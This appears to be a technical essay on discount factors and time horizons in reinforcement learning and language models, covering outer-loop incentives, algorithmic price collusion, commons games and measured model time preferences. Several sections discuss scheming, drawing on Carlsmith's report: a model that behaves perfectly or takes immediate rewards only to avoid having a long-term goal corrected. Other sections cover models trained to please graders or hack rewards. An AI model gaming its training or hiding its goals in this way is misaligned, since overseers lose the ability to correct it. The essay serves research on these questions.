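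This happens because an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 on every further step. The average for defecting soon drops below the average for cooperating, and the agent switches back. In the failed runs, both averages stayed near −0.07, which, given the rewards in the table, implies that the agent cooperated about 86% of the time. The failure occurred only when the agent started with cooperation as its previous action and an invented experience of defecting for −0.5 in its memory. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. Once established, though, the cooperation lasted at least 50,000 steps.

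None of these agents had a long-term goal. A policy that consists of one number can't represent the next step, let alone plan for it, so the training process had selected behaviour that led to more reward later. A more capable agent under the same selection might learn to plan, since a planner can adapt before it loses reward. It might also learn a collection of habits that happen to work, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

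### Context swapping and the recommender

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that another learner benefits from each cooperative act. A cooperator then loses 0.5 while a rival gains 1, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperators. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and all the Q-learning runs passed. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

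The same remedy failed in a more realistic simulation. A recommender predicted which of 10 article types each of 10 user types would click. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every 10 steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

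Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% but less when it was below, so testing only weak recommenders would have made the outer loop look harmless.

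Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. A company that swapped recommenders between groups of real users would have the same problem. The simulation is crude, and its designers built the feedback on users into it. It shows that an outer loop can increase such an effect, but not how large the effect is on real platforms.

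Ordinary training also changed the users, since a system can alter its inputs without any incentive to do so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) found the same with a different model of users. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users' preferences to a single point, and a myopic recommender did so less. A designer therefore has to compare the drift in preferences with the drift that would occur without the recommender, and with the drift that a learner without the outer loop would cause.

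### Later experiments on training and horizon

An outer loop can also make an agent more short-sighted. In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022), the outer loop adjusted γ directly, starting from a value too low for the task. Two standard methods failed to raise γ, and the agents ended up with the myopic policy. These methods evaluated policies using value estimates learned with the agent's own low γ, which made short-sighted policies look better. With separate value estimates for the outer loop, γ rose and the agents solved the task.

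More recent evidence suggests that short-horizon training can work as intended. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on tasks where each action brings new information about the right answer. Models rewarded only for the outcome made choices closest to those of a policy that plans the whole sequence, while models rewarded for each step's immediate progress were closest to a policy that looks one step ahead.

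Another version gave rewards along the way but left the same policies optimal as the outcome reward did, and the model still resembled the long-range planner. So the model's behaviour depended on how the rewards valued later progress rather than on how often they came. The comparison covers only a few candidate policies, and a model can be closest to the one-step policy without matching it.

### Two senses of "episode"

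Calling each step of the prisoner's dilemma an episode doesn't guarantee that training rewards nothing beyond that step. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural unit of activity, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, that period can't exceed six months, because no update can respond to anything later. It may be much shorter, but Carlsmith warns designers not to assume that it matches the intuitive episode.

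Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that each day can either take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. The standard policy-gradient argument is that the agent will learn to take the 1, because taking always earns 1 more than giving (11 versus 10 if the previous day's agent gave, 1 versus 0 if it didn't). Carlsmith is not fully convinced by this argument. If half the days follow a gift and the agent can't tell which, giving earns 5 on average. Giving on a day that follows a gift earns 10, which looks like a success, so training might at first reinforce giving.

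Training a language model, for example, encourages it to compute things now that will be useful for predicting later tokens, because a transformer reuses its earlier computations. A developer might miss this by treating each token's prediction as a separate episode, since each one receives its own score. Carlsmith also notes that outer loops can be informal, as when researchers try several algorithms and keep the one with the best later results. He expects this selection pressure to be much weaker than that of the training updates.

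Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so one transcript can contain several episodes. If a model does a task and then receives a separate reward for confessing its mistakes, the confession is its own episode. The work of many copies of a model may also form one episode if a single reward depends on all of it.

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and the discount factor γ is 1, the return from every action equals the return of the whole episode. Training then can't distinguish a model that optimises the whole episode's reward from one that optimises only the return from its current action. The two might behave differently if a later task rewarded steps separately.

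### Goals that reach past the episode

A model could acquire a goal that extends beyond the incentivised episode. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. As Carlsmith points out, a model that wants as many coins as possible over all time may score just as well, especially if nothing it can do in those ten minutes affects how many it can collect later. In that case, training would not favour the ten-minute goal over the longer-term one.

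Carlsmith's basic argument for expecting such goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to care about the problem being solved, and the problem still exists after five minutes. Any limit it learns may also be in the wrong units, such as 100 clicks, which might take a few minutes in training and weeks in use. Or a model might start with a jumble of habits and impulses, reflect on them, and decide that it really wants something long-term, as some people do.

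Short-horizon training can also teach long-term goals through its feedback. Farquhar and colleagues propose having an overseer approve actions for their later benefits. If the overseer judges those benefits well, a model might score highest by actually pursuing them.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could actively create a long-term goal. A model with a slightly wrong short-term goal loses some reward. If it cared about the distant future and understood that it was in training, it would have a reason to behave perfectly so that nobody changed it, and its score would rise. But training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step normally has to improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to the brain of someone who mainly wants to spend time with their family could make them devote their life to the far future. Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, though, because intuitions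 about what such small steps can produce are unreliable.

Training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. A model given five minutes to solve a problem would score badly if it spent them writing a letter urging humanity to solve it within a century. Developers can add to this pressure by offering a model fewer coins now or more coins after the episode, and penalising it for waiting. Carlsmith thinks this could work well on a model that does not yet understand that it is in training. Once it understands, a model with a long-term goal might pass the test by taking the coins now, only to avoid having that goal corrected.

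### Whether capable agents converge on long-term goals

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether a very capable agent could keep a short horizon. Those who doubt it argue that long-term thinking is useful for short-term tasks. To move a rock, an agent has to treat it as a lasting object, and the same understanding applies a century from now. The skills for bringing about distant effects are also close to those for bringing about near ones. They add that nobody knows how to train an agent to think about the long term without also caring about it, so most of the capable systems that training is likely to produce would do both.

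The opposing argument is that an agent can predict the future without giving it any weight. An agent that prefers one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute has unusual preferences, but greater intelligence wouldn't show it that they were mistaken. Commenters on *Steering Behaviour: Testing for Non-Myopia in Language Models* discuss a small real example. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave a higher probability to "a" than to "an" when the word after the article was likely to be "tiger", so it seems to have anticipated a later word. But doing so improved its immediate prediction. A long-term preference would require it to give up some accuracy now to make later words easier to predict, and it didn't do that here.

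Self-modification doesn't clearly favour long horizons either. An agent with a five-step sliding horizon might constrain its later selves, but only to serve the rewards in its own five steps, which would shorten their horizon. The case for convergence therefore depends mainly on which agents training tends to produce. The rock example explains why a short-sighted agent might already have the skills to pursue long-term goals. A small change in its goals could then matter a great deal, but the example is weaker evidence that the change will happen.

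Developers' choices may matter more, because training an agent on tasks that last for weeks rewards planning over weeks, whether or not every capable agent would learn to plan that far ahead anyway.

### Evidence from language models

*Steering Behaviour* proposed one of the first tests for long-range behaviour in language models. The model chooses between two labelled phrases, one of them offensive, and its answer starts with a neutral label such as "A" or "B". Some prompts set the model up to repeat the whole phrase afterwards, and others to repeat only the label. If it avoids the offensive option more in the first case, it may be giving up accuracy on the label to do better on later words.

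Critics in the discussion doubted that this would reveal much. A competent model might avoid words that usually lead to offensive text regardless of how it was trained, and an instruction to be polite would produce the same bias in a myopic model. They also questioned whether looking ahead within a sentence is related to the kind of planning that worries safety researchers. A model might predict one word less accurately to improve its prediction of the next, and still not plan for anything after the conversation.

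Researchers still dispute the evidence on preferences that outlast an episode. Sceptics argue that if models had a strategic preference for completing tasks, they would try to obtain more tasks or persuade users to provide them. Models rarely do this, and mostly seem to just carry out the current instruction. Others, who tested OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disagree. They varied their scenarios to rule out simpler explanations, and say that neither confusion nor following instructions fully accounts for what the models did. Even if they are right, a model could be imitating a far-sighted character from its training text. That might matter in practice, but it would not show that the model had a stable preference of its own.

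*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a model is trying to achieve, by testing whether it follows what it thinks a grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set swaps these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

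In versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training, this difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the differences between other authorities stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, Højmark and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards, and the difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

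These results show that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but they don't show how far ahead the model looks. A model that wants approval only for its current answer would behave the same way as one that pleases the grader to protect a long-term plan. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), from the same research group, says that current models probably want approval for its own sake, though the results fit either explanation. It suggests changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have power over its long-term goal. If the model stops trying to please graders once it believes they have no such power, that would be evidence of a motive beyond the current episode.

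### Checks a designer can run

A designer can start by listing every process that selects on later results. These include population-based training, hyperparameter tuning, choosing which saved version to release, and retraining on data that earlier versions influenced. For each process, the designer can note how long after an action the result arrives and whether the process copies the learned policy or only hyperparameters. Population-based training copies both, which gives it unusually direct control over behaviour. The designer should also record which actions share a reward, since these groups may not match the episodes defined in the code.

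The next step is to build a small task in which an action lowers reward now but raises it beyond the intended horizon. In Krueger and colleagues' game, the designer can also change how cooperating affects immediate reward, which provides a useful control. If cooperating and defecting give the same immediate reward, a myopic agent has no reason to prefer either, so a steady preference for cooperating across many runs would suggest a bias towards later reward. A myopic agent that still defects when cooperating gives more immediate reward has a learning problem.

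The designer can then train agents with and without each outer loop, at several interval lengths, population sizes and starting points. A few runs are not enough. If a third of runs fail, as with Q-learning from its special start, three runs have a 30% chance of all passing, while ten have less than a 2% chance. Swapping contexts between learners, so that agents no longer receive the results of their own actions, helps to find the cause. If the far-sighted behaviour then disappears, selection on those results probably produced it. This comparison is informative only while the environments remain similar.

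For a language model, describing the game in a prompt is a poor test, because the answer may depend on wording or imitation. Training the model briefly on the task with γ = 0 is more direct, preferably using an unfamiliar version of the game, since the published one may be in its training data. The designer can then move the delayed reward from just inside the episode to just outside it and change nothing else. A myopic model should take the immediate reward in both cases, and one that cares about the whole episode should wait only in the first. If the model waits in both, its preference extends past the episode. A model might also take the immediate reward only to avoid correction. Repeating the comparison after telling the model that nobody will train it on the result may expose this, provided that the model believes it.

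## Setting patience when several agents learn together

When several agents learn together, much of an agent's later reward depends on how the others respond, whereas in the game against one's past self it followed automatically from the agent's own earlier action. The agent's best policy therefore depends on the others' policies as well as its own γ, so a designer can't calculate switching points from rewards and delays alone.

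### When retaliation sustains cooperation

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at every step whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. In a single round, each agent therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

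Suppose both agents follow a rule called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other agent defects and then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets R at every step, for a return of R/(1−γ). An agent that defects gets T once and P from then on, for a return of T + γP/(1−γ). Multiplying both returns by 1−γ shows that cooperating is at least as good if

R ≥ (1−γ)T + γP

which rearranges to

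γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold for γ is 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. At γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 and defecting is worth 5.4, so the threat of permanent retaliation no longer deters the agent from defecting.

Milder punishments require more patience. If both agents defect for two steps after a defection and then cooperate again, the defector gains 2 and later loses 2γ + 2γ², so γ must be at least 0.62. If the punishment lasts only one step, the loss of 2γ is smaller than the gain at every γ below 1.

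### Why more patience makes behaviour harder to predict

Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Two agents that always defect are in equilibrium at every γ, because neither can do better by changing only its own policy.

A group of results called the folk theorem generalises this. If the agents are patient enough, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce can arise in an equilibrium, as long as each agent gets more than it could secure for itself against hostile opponents.

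For example, let S be 0, and suppose one agent exploits the other every third round and both cooperate in between. The exploiter averages 3.67 per round and its partner averages 2, still more than the 1 from mutual defection. At γ = 0.6, grim trigger can sustain full cooperation but not this unequal arrangement, because the partner would defect in the round before it is due to be exploited. When γ is above about 0.74, grim trigger can sustain both.

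A single agent in a finite problem settles on a Blackwell optimal policy as γ rises, but with several agents, raising γ tends to add new equilibria while mutual defection remains one of them. The folk theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will learn, so a designer has to find out.

### Sellers that learn to charge high prices

Pricing is the best-studied case. Two sellers that compete on price face a similar dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other but both earn more if neither does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learning sellers set prices in a simulated market. Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. Nobody told the sellers to collude, and they could not communicate. In the main set-up, γ was 0.95. A run ended when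 neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took several hundred thousand periods or more.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (one-shot competition) to 100% (all sellers acting as a single monopoly). Across a wide range of learning settings, average profits were between 70% and 90%. In the set-up they studied most closely, average profits were 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

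To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period after learning had finished. When both sellers had settled on 1.78, for instance, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting and then return to high prices.

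When they lowered γ, profits fell smoothly from over 80% to 16% at γ = 0.35. Rounding alone could account for about 12%, because the sellers could choose only certain prices. Grim trigger can sustain monopoly prices in this market only when γ is above about 0.40, but profits began to fall while γ was still well above that threshold. A designer therefore can't assume that collusion stops at the theoretical threshold.

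The effect reversed at both ends of the range. Profits rose slightly as γ fell below 0.35 and fell as γ came very close to 1. Calvano and colleagues attribute both reversals to the way γ affects learning. In Q-learning, γ also affects how much weight new rewards get relative to old estimates, so lowering it makes the estimates change faster and can disrupt learning. Q-learning is also known to work badly when γ is near 1. Changing γ therefore changed both the sellers' patience and how well they learned.

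### Whether threats keep the prices high

If threats of punishment keep prices high, a low enough γ should remove the incentive to obey them. But high prices can also persist because the sellers never discover that undercutting would be more profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes the first case as genuine collusion and the second as spurious. A 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, discussed by Calvano and colleagues, provides older evidence of spurious collusion. In it, Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Myopic firms without memory restricted output even more than far-sighted firms with memory, although the myopic firms could neither punish a rival nor care about future punishment.

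Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the pricing experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and γ = 0.95. They also found high prices, and forcing a seller to cut its price for one period before returning to its old policy was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then froze each seller's policy and calculated the other seller's best plan against it, which raised that other seller's discounted profits by 17.5% on average. The punishment was therefore usually enough to deter a one-period cut, but it did not deter a better-planned deviation.

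The apparent punishment also followed a price increase. When the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its price and then returned to the old level, much as it did after an undercut. In 89% of pairs, every possible combination of previous prices eventually led back to the same outcome.

Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing, in 92% of their sessions, and concluded that the sellers could restart cooperation after any disturbance. They also argued that a mechanical return to the old price wouldn't explain why both sellers reacted to small cuts by cutting further. That argument isn't decisive, because a policy stored as a table can set any price on its way back to the old one. The return of prices is therefore only weak evidence of a threat. Some deviations were also profitable, which is direct evidence that any threat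 was incomplete.

The two papers still disagree about how close the sellers were to an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, each seller's policy was a best response to the other's at the prices they actually charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. They think the earlier check considered one-step improvements, while theirs considered whole plans. They also trained most of their sellers for a fixed period. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, so incomplete training explains some of the difference, but probably not all.

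In another test, they paired trained sellers with a scripted opponent that played grim trigger and began at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut it and set off permanent retaliation. The sellers' γ of 0.95 was far above the theoretical threshold for cooperation of about 0.40, but they had never learned how this opponent would respond. A high γ deters undercutting only if the agent's value estimates account for the retaliation.

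It's also unclear how far these results apply to real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in pricing, and cites work in which enough exploration removed the collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes other learning algorithms that reached high prices when they could explore only a little, even though they kept too little information about the past to threaten or punish anyone.

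A language model that sets prices in response to a prompt may have no discount factor that the seller can lower. The seller can tell it to maximise this month's profit or this year's, but would have to test whether that instruction changes how the model responds to a rival.

### Overpricing at any horizon

In some markets, shortening the agents' horizon doesn't remove the incentive to push prices up. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a financial market with two learning agents. A market taker decides how much to buy or sell, and a market maker decides how strongly each trade moves the price. Each agent tries to increase its wealth, meaning its cash plus the value of its holdings at the current market price. Overpricing means that the price is higher than it would have been under the same outside shocks if trades had not moved it.

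In this model, the traded price equals the expected next price, so neither agent expects to profit from the exchange itself. An agent's expected gain over one step is therefore

expected change in price × amount of the asset it holds

Suppose the maker holds 60 units, the taker holds 40 and the price is 10. If their policies together raise the expected price by 1%, the maker expects to gain 6 and the taker 4. Both gain as soon as the price rises, so neither needs patience or a threat to push it up.

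Foscari and colleagues prove that a broad class of learning methods reaches policies with persistent overpricing in finite time, provided that the average progress of the updates is large enough relative to their noise. In their simulations, the agents learned policies under which purchases raised the price but sales had almost no effect on it. When the researchers replaced the one-step objective with the undiscounted long-run growth rate of wealth, the agents had the same incentive and learned the same kind of policy.

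The result depends on what the agents own and how they measure their wealth. Neither agent may borrow, or sell assets it doesn't have, and their total holdings must be positive. In a prediction market, every bet on an outcome has a matching bet against it, so total holdings are zero and one side loses whatever the other gains from a price change. The model therefore predicts no overpricing there. The agents also value their holdings at the market price, though they never have to sell everything at that price. Foscari and colleagues don't expect real prices to rise without limit, because the model leaves out forces that would hold them back. A designer worried about this incentive would have to change how the agents value their holdings, because changing γ doesn't remove the incentive.

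### Cooperation under a risk of collapse

Patience can also support cooperation without retaliation if damaging the environment harms the agents later. Earlier single-agent results showed this for one society deciding how heavily to exploit its environment. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) study several actors who share an environment. They relate the actors' time preferences to how fast the environment collapses and recovers, how severe the collapse is and how many actors there are. They complemented the analysis of equilibria with actor-critic learning agents, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary, *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020).

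In *Dynamic Interactions*, Barfuss (2024) derives the incentives for two agents. In the prosperous state, an agent can give up some reward to contribute to a common fund, which grows by some factor and is shared equally. Each agent that doesn't contribute adds to the chance of collapse. After a collapse, both agents suffer a loss at every step until the environment recovers. Each agent's action depends only on the state of the environment, so it can't punish the other for an earlier choice.

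As an example, let a contribution cost 5 and let the fund grow by a factor of 1.2. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse per step, the degraded state costs each agent 5 per step, and the chance of recovery is 1% per step. From the prosperous state, the expected reward for the current step is:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.0 | −2.3 |
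| Defect | 2.2 | −1.0 |

A myopic agent defects whether its partner cooperates or defects. By Barfuss's formulas, an agent should cooperate with a cooperating partner once γ is above about 0.67, but with a defecting partner only once γ is above about 0.91. Below the lower threshold, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, which is the "tragedy" in the 2020 paper's title. Between the thresholds, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above the higher threshold, both cooperate, which is the "comedy". Joosten (2011), in *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem*, similarly finds that the kind of dilemma facing people who share a fishery depends on how they discount.

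Learning agents show the same three ranges of the discount factor γ. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) replaced a noisy learning algorithm with equations for its average behaviour and ran them from 250 random starting policies at each discount factor. With the same probabilities of collapse and recovery as in the example, the agents always learned to defect when γ was below 0.7 and always learned to cooperate when it was above 0.85. In between, the result depended on their starting policies, and sometimes a tiny difference in one agent's initial willingness to cooperate changed what both learned to do.

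Learning was also slowest at intermediate discount factors. At γ of about 0.75, it took roughly twice as long as at low values and ten times as long as at high ones. In one example, two runs appeared to have settled after about 180 steps and barely changed for over 200 more before moving to opposite outcomes, so a designer who stopped training during that pause would have misjudged both.

When Barfuss and colleagues changed γ slowly during learning, the agents' behaviour also depended on earlier values of γ. As γ rose, the agents switched from defecting to cooperating at about 0.83. When it fell again, they kept cooperating until about 0.7. At γ = 0.75, they would therefore defect if γ had risen from 0.6 but cooperate if it had fallen from 0.9. A designer might establish cooperation by raising γ and then lowering it again, as long as the agents keep learning together and nothing else disturbs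 them. These results come from two agents with idealised learning, and random updates could push real learners from one outcome to the other.

### Controlling only one agent's patience

Most of these results assume that every agent has the same γ, but a designer may control only one agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 0.5, grim trigger fails if one agent's γ is 0.3, even if the other's is 0.99, because the impatient agent will defect despite the threat. In theory, then, a designer can prevent collusion that relies on threats by making one seller impatient, but can't produce cooperation by making one agent patient if the other is still impatient. The profit figures for Q-learning sellers don't test this, because both sellers had the same γ.

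In the collapse game, a more patient agent may cooperate even when its partner doesn't. In the example above, suppose the partner always defects. At γ = 0.8, the designer's agent does best by defecting too, and the environment collapses after 5 steps on average. At γ = 0.95, it does best by cooperating, which delays the average collapse to 10 steps but doesn't prevent it. Nearly all the benefit of raising γ goes to the partner, whose average reward per step, weighted at γ = 0.95, rises from −4.05 to −2.23, while the cooperating agent's rises only from −4.05 to −3.96.

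The partner's training matters as well as its patience. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen sellers from different training runs, all with the same γ and training method, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. The high prices had depended on how each seller's policy fitted its original partner's. If the sellers can keep learning, high prices may partly return, though in the original experiments this took tens of thousands of periods.

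Before relying on a particular γ, a designer should test the agent with partners from other training runs, including ones with higher and lower discount factors and ones that retaliate. The designer should run each test with learning switched off, to see what the agent has already learned, and again with learning on, to see what it may learn from a new partner.

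## Measuring the time preference a trained model acts on

A designer who tests an agent with partners of different patience needs to know how patient those partners are. If another developer trained a partner, or if it is a general-purpose language model, the designer may have no γ to look up. The designer then has to infer the partner's time preference from its behaviour, as economists do with people.

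### From choices to a discount curve

The experimenter usually offers the model a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, keeping the delay fixed and varying one of the amounts until the model's preference switches. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in 12 months, it gives a reward 12 months away a weight of 0.5. The experimenter repeats this for other delays and fits a curve through the weights.

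Long delays best distinguish the candidate curves. An exponential and a hyperbolic function can both give a weight of 0.5 at 12 months, but at 60 months the exponential weight is 0.03 and the hyperbolic weight is 0.17. The exponential agent would therefore give up $1,000 now only for at least $32,000 in 60 months, while the hyperbolic agent would accept $6,000.

The next step is to add the same delay to both options and check whether the preference reverses. The hyperbolic agent above prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in 12 months, but it prefers $1,500 in 60 months to $1,000 in 48. An exponential agent would make the same choice both times. An agent with hyperbolic weights fixed to calendar dates would give the same two answers as the hyperbolic agent, but would still choose the $1,500 when month 48 arrived. To test whether an agent reverses its plan, the experimenter therefore has to ask again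 after 48 months, or at least tell a language model that 48 months have passed.

Finally, the experimenter can check whether the model acts on its preference in a task with a deadline. Suppose a coding agent can convert one file per step by hand, or spend ten steps writing a script that then converts three files per step. An undiscounted agent should write the script if it has more than 15 steps. With γ = 0.99 per step it needs at least 16 steps, and with γ = 0.9 it needs at least 36. Running the task with deadlines from 12 to 50 steps would give a rough measure of the agent's patience, if the agent knows how much the script would help.

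### A hyperbolic curve for GPT-4o

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted discount functions to language models' choices between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which the model was indifferent between the two, then compared how well exponential and hyperbolic functions fitted these estimates. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbolic function fitted closely and the exponential one fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general capability, as measured by a broad knowledge test, while the exponential fit got worse.

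The researchers left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models. They also conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the discount curve alone doesn't show this. The hyperbola above gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.17, but an exponential function that falls by 1% a month gives it 0.55. The sooner reward in these experiments was always immediate, so the results don't show whether the models would reverse their plans.

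### What a choice about money measures

A model's choices about money may reveal its estimate of the interest rate rather than its patience. Someone who can save and borrow at 5% a year should prefer $1,060 in a year to $1,000 now, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against the later payment to spend today. If a model chose this way using a constant interest rate, its discount curve would be exponential. GPT-4o's curve isn't, so its answers probably reflect more than an interest calculation.

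The models' time preferences could also come from human text, since people discount roughly hyperbolically. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explain why preferences grow more alike as models get larger, but they reject the idea that models merely repeat opinions. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

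These results show that a model's preferences carry over from one kind of question to another. They don't rule out imitation, because a good imitator of orderly human preferences would also give orderly answers. For an overseer, the origin of a preference matters less than whether the model acts on it. One useful check is whether the switching point follows an interest rate stated in the prompt. Another is whether the answers about money match behaviour in something like the file-conversion task, where the model can't borrow against later progress.

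### Patience that depends on the question

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire from addiction research with 27 choices between a small sum today and a larger one after a delay. The answers give an estimate of k, the hyperbolic discount rate per day. The last column of the table follows from k.

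| Respondent | k per day | Value now of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| People without a heroin addiction | 0.013 | $17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $63 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $63 |

On these figures, the models discount five to eight times less steeply than people. A finer test in the same study suggests the opposite. For each question, the researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum at which the model changed its answer, up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, which would make it less patient than people. Qwen3-8B changed its answer on only 8 questions, and on the others the researchers found no sum within the limit that made it wait. The comparison with people is uneven because the human figure comes from the questionnaire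 alone.

The models may not have a single k. When asked to reason before answering, Qwen3-4B preferred $31 now to $620 in a week, on the grounds that the money could be useful for immediate needs. When also told to answer as a heroin patient, it preferred $47 now to $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait for $925. It gave almost the same reasons at $924 and $925, all of them for taking the money now, so an overseer who read only the reasoning would have predicted the wrong choice at $925.

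Qwen3-8B became more willing to wait for money when playing the role of a heroin patient, although real heroin patients discount delayed rewards more steeply than other people. It wrote about recovery and self-control, and once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. This behaviour looks like imitation of writing about addiction treatment and is hard to explain as a preference about money.

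A search for one switching point assumes that the model's answer changes only once as the later sum grows. An experimenter can check this by asking about several sums on each side of the switch, repeating each question and presenting the options in both orders.

### Why an earlier study found impatient models

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found that all three models it analysed for time preference discounted more steeply than people. Ross, Kim and Lo offered models a choice between sums of up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after delays of 1 month to 50 years, and asked each question 100 times. Of nine models, they analysed only the three, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, that preferred some money to none and whose valuations fell steadily with delay.

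These models were older than the ones in the 2026 study, and the questions differed too. The questionnaire uses small sums and delays of weeks or months, while Ross and colleagues used larger sums and delays of up to half a century. If a model's choices don't follow a single hyperbola, fitting one to such different ranges will give different values of k.

The human benchmarks also differ with the size of the sum, because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. A model that discounted all sums at the same rate could therefore look more patient than people in a study using $50 and less patient than people in a study using $1,000.

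Neither study isolates the effect of any one of these differences. But the finer test of Qwen3-4B shows that changing how researchers ask can reverse how the same model compares with people.

### Choosing a payment that misses the deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could respect a deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts told it to pick the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon. At horizons of one, two and five years, only the six-month payment arrives in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment anyway.

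| Horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |

The first model, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage, was the main subject of the study. Its 47–53% mostly reflects the order of the options rather than uncertainty. At these horizons, it tended to pick whichever option came first, and it kept its choice in at most 6% of cases when the researchers swapped the order. An experimenter who always listed the six-month payment first would have concluded that the model respected deadlines almost perfectly.

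Only commercial frontier models chose the six-month payment 95–100% of the time: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models followed a cut-off rule, "under ten years, take the early payment", rather than reasoning about which payment would arrive in time. The switch to the later payment at ten years can't establish this, because that payment always arrived at ten years and a model that reasoned correctly would switch there too.

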